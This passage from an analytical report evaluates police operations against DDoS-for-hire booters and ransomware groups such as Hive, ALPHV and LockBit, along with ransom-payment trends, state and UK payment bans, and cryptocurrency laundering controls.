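Before the December 2022 seizures, the NCA set up websites that looked like booters. Anyone who registered received a warning instead of access to attacks, and police visited a few of them at home. The fake sites attracted 7,001 visits in about two months. On their busiest day, 30 December, they drew about a third as many visits as all the seized and reopened sites together, but interest faded about a week later.

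The NCA revealed the scheme in March 2023. Customers could no longer be sure whether an unfamiliar booter was a police site, which made it harder for new booters to win trust. Some HackForums users warned others to avoid such sites altogether. Vu and colleagues found that users there were more worried about arrest than five years earlier, when many dismissed the British police as incompetent. Weekly messages in the seized booters' Telegram channels fell from about 1,000 to 300 over two months.

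These signs of distrust don't show how many attacks the fake sites prevented. The NCA was also posting warnings on HackForums, Dutch police were posting them in chat channels, and HackForums users were already turning from attacks to fraud. Police later tried to discredit the ransomware group LockBit in a similar way.

### Why warnings may work on these customers

A warning can change people's behaviour only if they didn't already know about the risk or hadn't taken it seriously. Many booter customers believe the service is legal or that nobody enforces the law. They also take few precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a service that hides the visitor's IP address, and none came through Tor, the best-known anonymity network. By contrast, research that Vu and colleagues cite found that customers of a Bitcoin mixing service, which disguises where money came from,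 hid their addresses in over 60% of transactions.

Booter customers also lose little by stopping, because a $20 subscription only gives them a way to annoy an opponent. An advertisement is unlikely to have much effect on a ransomware affiliate, who already knows that extortion is a crime and may have a large income to give up.

Search advertisements also reach people before their first purchase. In Britain the campaign stopped attacks from rising but didn't reduce them, which suggests that it discouraged new customers more than existing ones. Collier and colleagues think that customers weren't carefully weighing the risk of punishment, and that the campaign worked by undermining the shared belief that these attacks are harmless and effectively legal. News of prison sentences had no consistent effect on attacks. One study of online drug markets, whose customers know they are breaking the law,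 found that sales rose after a well-publicised sentence.

Police now combine seizures with measures aimed at customers. Between April and August 2024 the NCA sent Google at least 25 requests to remove booters from its search results, and booters have since almost disappeared from those results. This makes it harder for a curious teenager to find a booter, but not for an experienced customer who follows one on Telegram.

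### Operations in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 operation coordinated from Poland led to the arrest of four administrators and the seizure of nine domain names, according to Ciberia's *Takedown of a DDoS-as-a-Service Operation*. In a larger operation involving 21 countries on 13 April 2026, police took down 53 domains, arrested four people and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The warnings equal about 2.5% of the three million accounts police uncovered, although some customers probably had several accounts and others may never have ordered an attack.

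American authorities have seized more than 100 booter domains in four years, according to *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska. In April 2026 they also searched the servers behind some booters, and American and Dutch agencies started a new search advertising campaign. Unlike seizing a domain name, searching a server may identify a supplier that serves many sites.

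In September 2026 the Justice Department seized the website of NightmareStresser, which had kept operating for nearly four years after a domain seizure in 2022. Greig (2026), in *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*, cites an estimate that the service had more than 550,000 users. The department would not say whether it had arrested anyone this time.

There appears to be no published evaluation of the 2025 and 2026 operations. *‘Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control’* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the security company Link11 counted 42% fewer attacks on European organisations in the first half of 2026. The article attributes the fall partly to the police, but Link11's count doesn't separate booter attacks from others. The April operation also came more than halfway through the period, after the authorities had acted against four large device botnets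 in March. The remaining attacks set new records for bandwidth and total data, so disruption did not necessarily fall with the number of attacks.

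## Police operations against ransomware groups and their suppliers

The leaders of many large ransomware groups live in Russia, beyond the reach of the police forces that took down the booters. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* concludes that Russia now uses cybercriminals as instruments of foreign policy, and that some detentions and releases are tied to its diplomacy. Western police have rarely been able to arrest these leaders, and since 2021 they have concentrated on the servers, money and reputations that the gangs depend on.

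### Who does what in a ransomware attack

Ransomware-as-a-service divides an attack among specialists, although one gang may fill several of these roles.

| Role | Contribution to an attack | Main operations |
|---|---|---|
| Loader operator | Infects machines and installs other criminals' malware | Emotet (2021), Qakbot (2023), Operation Endgame (2024–26) |
| Access seller | Sells a way into a company's network, often with stolen passwords | Endgame's actions against password-stealing malware such as StealC |
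| Core group | Supplies the ransomware, the affiliates' control panel and the leak site, where it publishes stolen files | Hive (2023), ALPHV (2023), LockBit (2024) |
| Affiliate | Breaks in or buys access, steals and encrypts files, negotiates | Arrests, and the exposure of LockBit's affiliates |

The core group and its affiliates have to trust each other with money. In most programmes the core group collects the ransom and passes on the affiliate's share, so a dishonest core group can keep everything. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, explains that LockBit's victims instead paid the affiliate, who then forwarded 20%. Only then did LockBit's administrator hand over the program that decrypted the files, so victims had to trust both the affiliate and the administrator.

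### Emotet and Qakbot

Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold access to the infected machines. In January 2021 police in Europe and North America took over its control servers, and that April they used the servers to delete Emotet from the machines. In November, ten months after the takeover, machines infected with another loader, Trickbot, began to install a new version of Emotet. Police had destroyed the botnet, but people who knew how to run it were still free and could rebuild it with another gang's help. Even so, the ten-month interruption was far longer than the few weeks that most spam and booter takedowns lasted.

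In August 2023 the FBI redirected about 700,000 machines infected with Qakbot to its own servers, which sent them a command to uninstall the malware. It also seized more than $8 million in cryptocurrency but announced no arrests. Within weeks, spammers who had distributed Qakbot switched to the loaders Pikabot and DarkGate, and a new version of Qakbot appeared in December. American prosecutors alleged in 2025 that Qakbot's leader had kept supplying ransomware gangs by other means.

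### Malware deliveries before and after three operations

*Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) used download records from 12 million users of Symantec's security products to measure the effects of three earlier operations. The records covered one day a week from October 2015 to September 2016. The study counted how often users' computers downloaded three kinds of malware and how many servers distributed them. All three kinds of malware sometimes delivered ransomware.

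Upatre, a loader that mainly installed the bank-fraud program Dyre, declined steeply for about five weeks after police in Moscow arrested Dyre's operators and seized equipment in November 2015. The following April, Upatre's operators moved to a new set of domain names. Dorkbot's network shrank briefly after a seizure in December, but the number of downloads hardly changed. From October to December, the authorities redirected domain names that Dridex used, but deliveries surged during the operation, and the number of servers kept rising until late February.

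Ife and colleagues suggest that Dridex's operators may have been retaliating, or that police had redirected the control servers but left the delivery servers alone. The records begin only eight days before the main Dridex operation, so there is almost no earlier trend to compare with, and the growth may have started before police acted. The Upatre result fits the spam data, where the largest lasting falls followed seizures. But Dorkbot's operators also lost servers to a seizure and recovered quickly.

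### Operation Endgame

When police attacked one loader at a time, customers could switch to another. Operation Endgame, an international campaign that began in May 2024, tried to disable several at once. The first round hit IcedID, SmokeLoader, Pikabot, Bumblebee, Trickbot and SystemBC. Police also used SmokeLoader's customer records to find people who had paid for installations, and arrested or questioned some of them in 2025. Later rounds took down the DanaBot botnet, the password stealer Rhadamanthys and websites where criminals checked whether antivirus programs would detect their malware.

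The latest round, in November 2026, disrupted 235 servers and 257 domains (Greig 2026, *DOJ*). More than 100 of the servers belonged to StealC, a password stealer that police had already disrupted once. The others served Gootloader and CastleRAT, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine. Gootloader's operators used hacked websites to infect visitors' computers and sold ransomware gangs access to those computers.

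The US Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reports that Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Attacks that used it cost 44 American ransomware victims $28.8 million, or about $650,000 each. Gootloader had far fewer infections than Rustock, which had more than a million, so the number of infections is a poor guide to the harm a loader can do. If Gootloader stayed offline for a year and nobody replaced it, American victims would avoid about $3.6 million in losses, based on the yearly average since 2018. The true figure could be higher, since investigators can't trace every attack to the loader that started it.

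Police mostly report Endgame's results as numbers of servers and domains, which criminals can replace. The price of access to a company's network would be a better sign of whether loaders have become scarce. Judging by the CryptoLocker figures, though, even a large price increase might stop few attacks.

### Hive: decryption keys without a takedown

The FBI gained access to Hive's network in July 2022 and kept this secret for six months. It copied decryption keys and gave them to more than 300 organisations that Hive was attacking and to over 1,000 earlier victims. In January 2023, the FBI and its foreign partners seized the servers. Duo's *Challenges remain in evaluating ransomware crackdowns* reports the FBI's estimate that the keys prevented $130 million in payments.

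That estimate assumes that every victim would have paid Hive's demand in full. If 40% of them would have paid, after negotiating the price down by half, the saving would be $26 million. But the estimate also leaves out any effect the operation had on affiliates' other attacks, as Duo points out. Victims who received a key could also recover their files sooner, whether or not they would have paid.

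Secret access to Hive's servers helped only organisations the FBI could identify, and the FBI found that only about a fifth of Hive's victims had reported the attack. Hive also kept attacking new victims while the FBI had access, so the FBI had to weigh that harm against the decryption keys it would lose by seizing the servers.

Hive never listed another victim after the seizure. Nine months later, a group called Hunters International appeared with much of Hive's code. Hive's operators said they had sold the code.

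### ALPHV: the group's answer

The leak site of ALPHV, a ransomware group also known as BlackCat, went offline for more than 30 hours from 7 December 2023. On 19 December, an FBI banner replaced the site, according to Arete's *Law enforcement actions leave ALPHV/BlackCat scrambling to salvage operations*. The FBI had again obtained keys, and it offered a decryption tool to more than 500 victims.

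ALPHV restored its own page within hours. Its site ran on the Tor network, where anyone who holds a site's secret key can choose which server visitors reach. The FBI and ALPHV both had the key, so each repeatedly redirected visitors to its own server. ALPHV then offered affiliates 90% of each ransom and allowed them to attack hospitals, which it had previously forbidden. Over the next two months, healthcare organisations became the largest group of victims it listed.

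In February 2024 an ALPHV affiliate attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. The company paid $22 million. The affiliate complained that ALPHV's leaders had kept all of it, and in March the leaders posted a fake police notice and closed the group. The FBI operation may have made them more willing to cheat their affiliates and quit. It may also have contributed to the attack itself, which disrupted pharmacies and hospitals across the country, although affiliates had attacked hospitals before, despite the group's rule against it.

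### LockBit, step by step

LockBit was responsible for about a quarter of ransomware attacks in the year before police acted against it, according to the National Crime Agency's *Operation Cronos*. Investigators from the NCA, the FBI and nine other countries had secretly gained access to its systems. They cut off its services on 19 February 2024 and announced the operation the next day.

According to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*, the NCA took control of LockBit's leak site and the panel that affiliates used to prepare attacks. It also obtained the group's source code and more than 1,000 decryption keys, a total that later rose to over 2,500. Its partners seized the servers behind LockBit's data-theft tool, took down 28 servers belonging to affiliates and froze over 200 cryptocurrency accounts. Police arrested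 two people in Poland and Ukraine.

The NCA then redesigned the leak site in LockBit's own style, published information about the gang there for a week, and closed it. Affiliates who logged in to the panel saw a message addressing them by user name, according to TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years*. S-RM (2024), a security consultancy, calls this "trolling" and argues that it served a practical purpose, because affiliates will avoid a group that can't keep them anonymous.

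The police also showed that LockBit had lied to its victims. It had kept stolen data after companies paid to have it deleted, and some of its decryption programs didn't work. In December 2022, LockBit apologised for an attack on a children's hospital and said it had expelled the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed, prepared 127 attacks and negotiated with 50 victims.

On 7 May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named LockBit's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and imposed sanctions on him. He had previously offered $10 million to anyone who could identify him. The American government now offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. Police arrested four more people linked to LockBit that autumn.

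### How far LockBit fell

LockBit was back online within five days of the police operation against it. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) checked the group's leak site every six hours from June 2023 to December 2024 and recorded 1,856 victims. They found that fewer new victims appeared in the months after LockBit's return, and that the group maintained fewer backup copies of its site.

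The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73% by May 2024. It also says that active affiliates fell from 194 to 69, but these figures aren't directly comparable. The 194 had joined over about two years, and some had never prepared an attack, whereas the 69 were active in a period of less than three months.

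Counts from the leak site are also unreliable, because LockBit padded the new site with old victims and other groups' attacks. S-RM found a decline between the first 12 weeks of 2023 and the same weeks of 2024, but seven of the 2024 weeks came before the operation.

In the internal database that leaked in May 2025, 18 of 156 attacks on companies (11.5%) ended in payment. Gray and colleagues compared this with the NCA's figures and concluded that the share of attacks that ended in payment had fallen from 54%, but the 54% is the share of attack-building affiliates who ever received a ransom (80 of 148). The table therefore compares affiliates with affiliates.

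| Affiliates who... | Up to February 2024 | December 2024 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 194 | 75 |
| Built at least one attack | 148 | 54 |
| Negotiated with a victim | 119 | 35 |
| Received a ransom | Up to 80 | 10 |

By this measure, the success rate fell from 54% to 19%. Even these figures probably exaggerate the decline, because the later affiliates had at most about four months to collect a payment.

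At least 2,110 victims negotiated with LockBit in the 20 months before the operation, or about 105 a month. The leaked database contains 81 negotiations in just over four months, or about 19 a month, which is 82% lower. The true decline may be smaller, because LockBit's leader said that the leak affected only a minor "lite" panel. But Castaño and colleagues cite an estimate from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis that LockBit's revenue also fell by almost 80%.

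LockBit's remaining business was also poor. The 18 ransoms came to $2.46 million, but one payment made up 86% of that, and the other 17 averaged about $20,000. Gray and colleagues found that LockBit had stopped vetting its recruits and let anyone join for $777. They suggest that experienced affiliates had left and LockBit was trying to replace them with beginners.

LockBit has kept trying to return. It released version 4.0 in December 2024 and, despite the leak, version 5.0 in September 2025. SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (July 2026) still credited the operation with removing the one dominant group. "Dismantled" is too strong, but LockBit did lose its leading position.

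### How often groups stop

In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues looked for a general pattern in 12,250 victims that 134 groups had listed on leak sites by early March 2024. They found 29 interventions, including arrests, sanctions, seizures and releases of decryption tools. In 12 cases, the group had already stopped or changed its name before the intervention. In the other 17, eight groups continued, seven stopped and two took new names.

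The group stopped in five of the eight cases where someone took down its leak site, compared with two of the nine others. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in this direction, about one time in nine. The result is still interesting because nine of the 13 police officers, prosecutors and security experts the team interviewed had expected such takedowns to be mainly symbolic.

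The seven stops are weaker evidence than they first appear. Egregor accounts for two of them, because police arrested affiliates and took down its site within a week. DarkSide accounts for another, but Meurs and colleagues say that it came back as BlackMatter, ALPHV or both. It is also unclear whether police or the group itself took down DarkSide's site. Another stop is doubtful if Hunters International was Hive under a new name.

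The groups that continued did not clearly attack fewer victims. Meurs and colleagues compared total victims before and after each intervention and found no statistically significant change. The totals also cover periods of very different lengths. ALPHV had 687 victims in about two years before the FBI seizure and 64 in the 11 weeks after it, so its rate fell only from about 6.6 victims a week to 5.8. The LockBit data end two weeks after the operation.

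Meurs (2025), in *Examining Shocks to Ransomware Groups*, used a longer series, with 176 groups up to March 2025, and a method that takes time into account. A Cox model estimates how an event changes the risk that a leak site which is still running will close:

risk of closure = baseline risk × e^(b₁ × police action + b₂ × internal dispute)

If b₁ were 0.7, for example, police action would double the risk of a leak site closing (e^0.7 = 2.0). Meurs found that police action and internal disputes each shortened a site's life, and that the two together had the strongest effect. ALPHV fits this result because it ended after an FBI seizure and then a quarrel over $22 million. But a closed leak site shows only that a brand has gone, because its affiliates can join another group the same day.

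### Where the affiliates went

RansomHub, which opened in February 2024, recruited affiliates from LockBit and ALPHV and soon became one of the most active ransomware groups. The affiliate who said ALPHV had cheated him appears to have taken the data stolen from Change Healthcare to RansomHub to try to extort the company a second time. RansomHub went offline in April 2025, and many of its affiliates moved to Qilin and other groups.

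Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* also concludes that other groups benefited from LockBit's troubles. According to S-RM (2025), the number of active groups almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, probably because of the takedowns. An affiliate's skills and tools work with any group's ransomware, so affiliates can easily switch groups, as spammers could switch programmes when their pharmacy programme closed.

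### Lasting damage or regrouping

Supporters of the LockBit operation argue that it did damage that seizing servers alone could not have done. LockBit replaced its servers in five days, but more than a year later it was still recruiting beginners. S-RM also argues that public exposure makes criminals distrust each other, and notes that ransom payments slowed in 2024 even as the number of groups grew.

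This evidence is strong for LockBit itself, but it is harder to tell which part of the operation did the damage, because police took the servers, released the keys, exposed the affiliates and named the leader within three months. ALPHV offers a partial comparison, since the FBI seized its site and released a decryption tool but did not name its leader. ALPHV then listed victims almost as fast as before until it closed. This is consistent with exposure being the important part of the LockBit operation, but a single comparison can't establish that.

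The opposing view is that affiliates regroup and attacks continue to rise. By several companies' counts, leak sites listed roughly 50% more victims in 2025 than in 2024. But these sites mainly list victims who have not paid, so the count can also rise because more victims refuse to pay. If gangs attack 1,000 companies and 40% pay, 600 are left to list. If only 25% pay, the list grows to 750 with no increase in attacks. For refusals alone to lengthen the list by 50%, however, the share who pay would have to fall from 40% to 10% in a year. Attacks therefore probably increased, unless gangs invented many of the new victims.

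Both views can be correct, because one concerns a single group and the other the whole trade. Smeets, MacColl and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures*, recommend assessing effects on the group and on the trade separately. They also recommend asking how severe an effect is, how easily the group can reverse it and what message it sends. On the present evidence, the police operation did lasting harm to LockBit, but there is no good evidence that it reduced the total number of attacks for long.

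To find out, researchers would need to follow people instead of brands. Police have LockBit's register of affiliates, and payment addresses and attack methods can sometimes link the same person to a later group. They could compare these affiliates with those of groups that police left alone:

effect = change among LockBit's former affiliates − change among other affiliates

Suppose LockBit's affiliates carried out 100 attacks a month before the operation and 80 afterwards, including attacks for other groups, while other affiliates went from 100 to 130. The total would have risen from 200 to 210. But if LockBit's affiliates would otherwise have increased their attacks as much as the others did, the operation would have prevented 50 attacks a month (130 − 80). If they had also reached 130 after the operation, it would have prevented none. This comparison would overstate the benefit if other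 affiliates took over attacks that LockBit's affiliates had abandoned.

Researchers would also need counts that include victims who paid, perhaps from insurers and the companies that help victims recover. These counts matter more when police operations are repeated, because the effects of the operations overlap. Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) added 20 developments from July to September 2026 to its record of measures against ransomware. Police acted against another group, KillSec, on 30 September.

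If affiliates now consider every group risky, core groups should have to give them a larger share of ransoms. ALPHV raised its affiliates' share to 90% after the FBI seizure, but Qilin's affiliates were keeping 80–85% in 2025, little more than the 80% that was standard before these operations. The fear that damaged LockBit therefore does not seem to have made affiliates much more expensive for other groups to recruit.

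## Ransom payments: refusal, bans and laundering controls

An affiliate who moves to another ransomware group still needs victims to pay. Without costs and the core group's share, the ransomware profit formula gives the revenue of the whole trade:

revenue = attacks × share of victims who pay × average payment

Police operations are mostly meant to reduce the number of attacks. Backups, advice not to pay and payment bans lower the share of victims who pay. Laundering controls make a ransom harder to spend after the victim has paid it.

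### Revenue since 2023

Blockchain analysis companies estimate revenue by adding up payments to cryptocurrency addresses they have linked to ransomware. Chainalysis traced $1.23 billion for 2023, according to MEXC's *On-chain Ransomware Payments Declined to $820 Million in 2025*. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) gives $892 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025.

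These totals are incomplete because victims often conceal attacks and seldom publish the addresses they paid (*Showing the Receipts*, 2024). They also grow as analysts identify more payments. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million, a 35% fall according to CryptoSlate's *Crypto ransomware revenue drops 35% to $813 million in 2024*, but the revised total gives a fall of 27%. If the 2025 total grows by the same proportion, it will reach about $900 million and the decline since 2024 will disappear. TRM Labs separately estimates, in *New Disruption Opportunities in the Evolving Ransomware Ecosystem*, that payments were flat at about $850 million.

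Meanwhile, the number of victims that gangs claimed on their leak sites rose by 50% in 2025. Revenue per claimed victim therefore fell by about 39%:

(820 / 892) / 1.50 = 0.61

If the 2025 total were $900 million, the fall would be 33%. But claimed victims are a poor measure of attacks. Most victims who pay are missing from the lists, and the security company Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied other groups' victims.

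Reports to Britain's data protection regulator do not depend on leak sites. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) lists 607 ransomware reports for the first nine months of 2022, 895 for the same months of 2023 and 600 for 2024. Reports did not rise steadily over this period, but the figures end before the surge in claimed victims in 2025.

### Who counts as a victim

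The longest series on the share of victims who pay comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate. Coveware counts only its own cases and does not present them as a representative sample. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software, so it has an interest in showing that victims can refuse to pay. The yearly averages below come from Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, and the 2026 figures come from its second-quarter edition that year.

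| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 70% | 49% | 41% | 37% | 30% | 24% | 23% | 19% |

Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey with 2,158 respondents, found a much higher payment rate of 48%, but it counted only victims whose data attackers had encrypted. Attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, so if no other victims paid, the rate for all attacks was 27% (0.56 × 0.48), close to Coveware's.

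The two companies still disagree about the trend. Sophos found little change from its four-year average of about 50%. Coveware's overall rate may have fallen because more of its cases involve only stolen data, and just 15% of victims in those cases paid in the second quarter of 2026. But even if those cases made up half the total, about 23% of the other victims would have paid, far below the 77% in 2019.

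Chainalysis puts the share at 28% for 2025, without explaining how it calculated this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* gives 63% for the year before. Such a steep fall has odd implications. Suppose leak sites list every victim who refuses and nobody else. The 50% increase in listings, the change in revenue and each company's payment rates then imply the following changes from 2024 to 2025:

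| | With Chainalysis's rates | With Coveware's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Share who paid | 63% to 28% | 30% to 24% |
| Attacks | −23% | +38% |
| Number of payments | −66% | +9% |
| Average payment | +168% | −16% |

Almost flat revenue is thus consistent with two opposite accounts, and other data do not show which is right. The median payment that Chainalysis traced rose from $12,738 to $59,556, which fits the first account. But TRM Labs found that the number of ransomware brands receiving small payments, of $10,000 to $100,000, rose from 24 to 38, which fits the second.

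The median also cannot replace the average in the revenue formula. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the company's median payment halved to $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026, while its average rose by 176% to $1.88 million. A few very large payments can pull the average far above the median. If nine victims pay $150,000 each and a tenth pays $17.5 million, the average is almost $1.9 million.

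### Why more victims refuse

A victim who considers only its own losses can compare two outcomes:

highest ransom worth paying = loss if it refuses − loss if it pays

Suppose a company loses $100,000 each day its systems are down. In Coveware's cases, recovery takes eight days on average even with the attacker's decryption key. If the company could restore its backups in 12 days, the key would save four days and be worth at most $400,000. If the backups had failed and rebuilding took 30 days, the key would be worth up to $2.2 million.

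According to Veeam, two thirds of victims who decided to pay did so because their backups were unavailable. Most of these victims had made backups but hadn't noticed that they no longer worked as planned. Some attackers quietly make backups less frequent, then wait for the older copies to expire before encrypting anything. A company therefore needs to test whether it can restore its data, not just whether the backup program is running.

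Insurers may have helped reduce payments by demanding better security. Veeam reports that insurers, regulators and customers now penalise companies that fall short of a basic standard, but it does not estimate how much this has reduced payments.

Backups do not help a victim whose main worry is that attackers will publish stolen files. That victim is paying for a promise to delete the files and cannot check whether the attackers keep it. Police found in 2024 that LockBit had kept data after victims paid. In June 2026 the market intelligence company Klue told customers that a group called Icarus was deleting data stolen from Klue, reportedly after a ransom payment. Another criminal group then turned out to have samples of the data and threatened to leak them.

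The discovery about LockBit cannot have started the decline in payments, which began years earlier. The payment rate reported by Coveware rose from 28% in the quarter of the police operation to 36% in the next, before falling again. The record of CL0P, a group that steals data through flaws in file-transfer software, suggests that victims were already losing faith in such promises. In 2023, close to 20% of the more than 100 victims of its GoAnywhere campaign paid. Months later, about 2.5% of the more than 2,000 victims of its MOVEit campaign did. That was still more victims paying, roughly 50 compared with 20. None of the several hundred victims of a 2024 campaign paid.

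Sanctions give victims another reason to refuse to pay. McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware* describes American sanctions as the main legal obstacle to paying, because a company may break the law if the money goes to a sanctioned person. A victim may be unable to tell who is behind a ransomware brand. Britain has similar rules, but its authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only in 2026.

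All this evidence is observational, so it cannot separate the effects of backups, insurers, sanctions and distrust. Academic models such as *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) and *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) analyse incentives but don't measure how real victims decide. The Home Office cites interviews with victims and an industry study in which average costs, excluding the ransom, were $5.06 million for those who paid and $5.17 million for those who refused. That small gap may understate how much paying reduces other costs, because the worst-hit companies are probably the most likely to pay. Companies with working backups may also have better security staff and legal advice, either of which could make them more willing to refuse.

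### How low the payment rate would have to fall

Refusals to pay deter attacks only if the remaining ransoms no longer cover an attacker's costs. One of those costs, the average price of access to a victim's network, fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to figures that the security company Darkweb IQ gave Chainalysis. Police operations against loaders and access sellers have therefore not made access scarce overall, although access with administrator rights is still expensive. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in price to automation, AI tools and a large supply of stolen passwords.

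An affiliate who keeps 80% of a median ransom of $59,556 receives about $47,600, enough to buy access to 108 networks. Labour costs more than access. If each attack also took $10,000 of work, the affiliate would need about 22% of victims to pay to break even, which is near the current rate. Small-scale affiliates could therefore be close to losing money, while those who occasionally collect a million dollars can tolerate many more refusals. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that attackers seem to be "working harder for diminishing returns".

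### Payment bans in American states

In November 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to ban ransom payments by public bodies. The ban also forbids them to communicate with the attackers and requires them to notify the state's technology department immediately, according to The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments*. Florida followed in July 2022, and Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Dear Mary* (2024) also lists restrictions in Tennessee.

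Ransomware hit ten public bodies in North Carolina in the first half of 2022, and none of them paid, according to Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban*. This suggests that they obeyed the state's ban on ransom payments, but some or all of them might have refused to pay without it. The figures also don't show whether the ban reduced attacks.

Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, saw no clear decrease in attacks on public bodies barred from paying. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft who supports a complete ban, told Cybersecurity Dive that this evidence was too limited in scope, and that state bans do not necessarily reduce attacks. A gang that breaks in wherever it finds a weak password may not know the local law. No published study appears to compare trends in these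 states with trends elsewhere, so neither side has a good estimate of the bans' effect.

### Britain's proposed ban

On 3 December 2026 the British government announced a ban on ransom payments by public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure such as power stations. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) says the government will introduce the ban through the National Security Bill, so it is not yet law. Government policy already prevents the use of central government funds for ransoms, so the ban would mainly extend this restriction to private infrastructure operators and public bodies with other sources of money.

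Medium and large organisations will also have to report an attack within 72 hours and send a further report after 28 days. But Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of an earlier plan to make other victims declare a payment in advance. That plan would have let officials block payments that broke sanctions. Victims will now disclose a payment only after making it.

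The Home Office's 2025 assessment estimated that a targeted ban would cost £2.1 million over ten years. It did not put a value on the benefits, and it left out the extra recovery costs of victims who could no longer buy a decryption key. The department expected little displacement to other businesses because ransomware attacks are opportunistic. But the same reasoning suggests that a ban would do little to deter attacks on the organisations it covers, such as hospitals, at least until attackers learn to check whether a victim is allowed to pay.

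Checking whether a ban covers a particular victim may be difficult, because the government does not plan to publish a full list of the infrastructure operators covered. According to Martin, the government did not answer the question of why a ban would deter criminals who can't tell which victims it covers.

### Arguments for and against a wider ban

Supporters of a ban point out that each ransom helps finance attacks on other people, a harm that the victim has little reason to consider. Organisations also find it hard to keep a promise not to pay once an attack has started. In 2023, 40 members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international partnership of governments, and eight insurance bodies agreed in a non-binding statement that "relevant institutions" under those governments would not pay. In Sophos' 2026 survey, 72% of local and state government organisations whose data had been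 encrypted by attackers had paid, more than in any other sector. A ban that these organisations obeyed could therefore deprive attackers of a considerable source of income.

Daniel and colleagues, who chaired a task force on ransomware, argue that most organisations are not ready for a ban on ransom payments. A ban without exceptions could lead victims to pay in secret, which would deprive investigators of information. Exempting hospitals would give criminals a reason to attack them, but without an exemption, criminals might test the government by attacking essential services. They propose 16 preparatory steps, including minimum security standards and a fund to help victims recover, and expect these to take several years.

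A hospital without usable backups could be offline for much longer if it can't buy a decryption key. After the 2024 ransomware attack on Synnovis, which runs laboratory tests for the National Health Service, two London hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Veeam cites research that found a 35–41% increase in mortality at hospitals during ransomware attacks. These figures measure the harm from attacks, not the extra harm from refusing to pay, and even a hospital that pays has to decrypt and check its systems.

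A ban could therefore increase the harm from each attack while reducing the number of attacks. If it raised the average cost of recovery by 20%, attacks would have to fall by about 17% to keep the total cost unchanged (1 − 1/1.20). A government could lower that threshold by paying for backups and emergency support before the ban starts. Britain has announced £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses, but the ban does not cover most of them.

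### Laundering the ransom

Bitcoin payments appear on a public ledger, so criminals try to hide where a ransom came from before converting it to ordinary money. They may use a mixer, a service that pools many customers' coins and pays them out to new addresses, or a cross-chain bridge, which moves value between cryptocurrency networks. They then usually need an exchange to sell the coins. Most laundering controls take effect only after the ransom has reached the attacker, whereas a bank can stop a card sale before the money moves.

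Mixers used to handle 10–15% of ransomware laundering in a typical quarter. Chainalysis, quoted by TechTarget, credits sanctions and police action against the mixers ChipMixer, Tornado Cash and Sinbad with a substantial decline in mixer use by 2024. TRM Labs found that mixer activity fell by a further 37% in 2025, while activity involving cross-chain bridges grew by 66%. Launderers appear to have switched from mixers to bridges, although TRM Labs, which sells tracing software, argues that investigators can follow money across bridges more easily than criminals expect.

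Launderers can adapt easily. TRM Labs identified four successive versions of the laundering method used by Akira, a gang that received about $150 million in 2025. Akira then began sending some money through a bridge into Tornado Cash, one of the mixers that the authorities had tried to shut down.

Authorities also acted against exchanges in 2024, restricting the Russian exchange Cryptex, and Germany moved against 47 Russian-based exchanges, according to crypto.news' *Ransomware cashouts down 35% as victims snub demand*. Centralised exchanges, which hold customers' funds, still handled 39% of ransomware flows that year, slightly more than their usual share. Chainalysis also saw gangs leaving large sums in their own wallets and thought they had become more hesitant to cash out, which would inconvenience them but still leave them with the money.

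The best measure of success would be the fee launderers charge. If it rose from 10% to 20% of a ransom, the attackers would keep 11% less. There appears to be no published series of these fees, so it is unclear whether laundering has become more expensive. An action against another laundering service, AudiA6, came in June 2026, too late to affect the 2025 figures.

### Data theft, smaller victims and total harm

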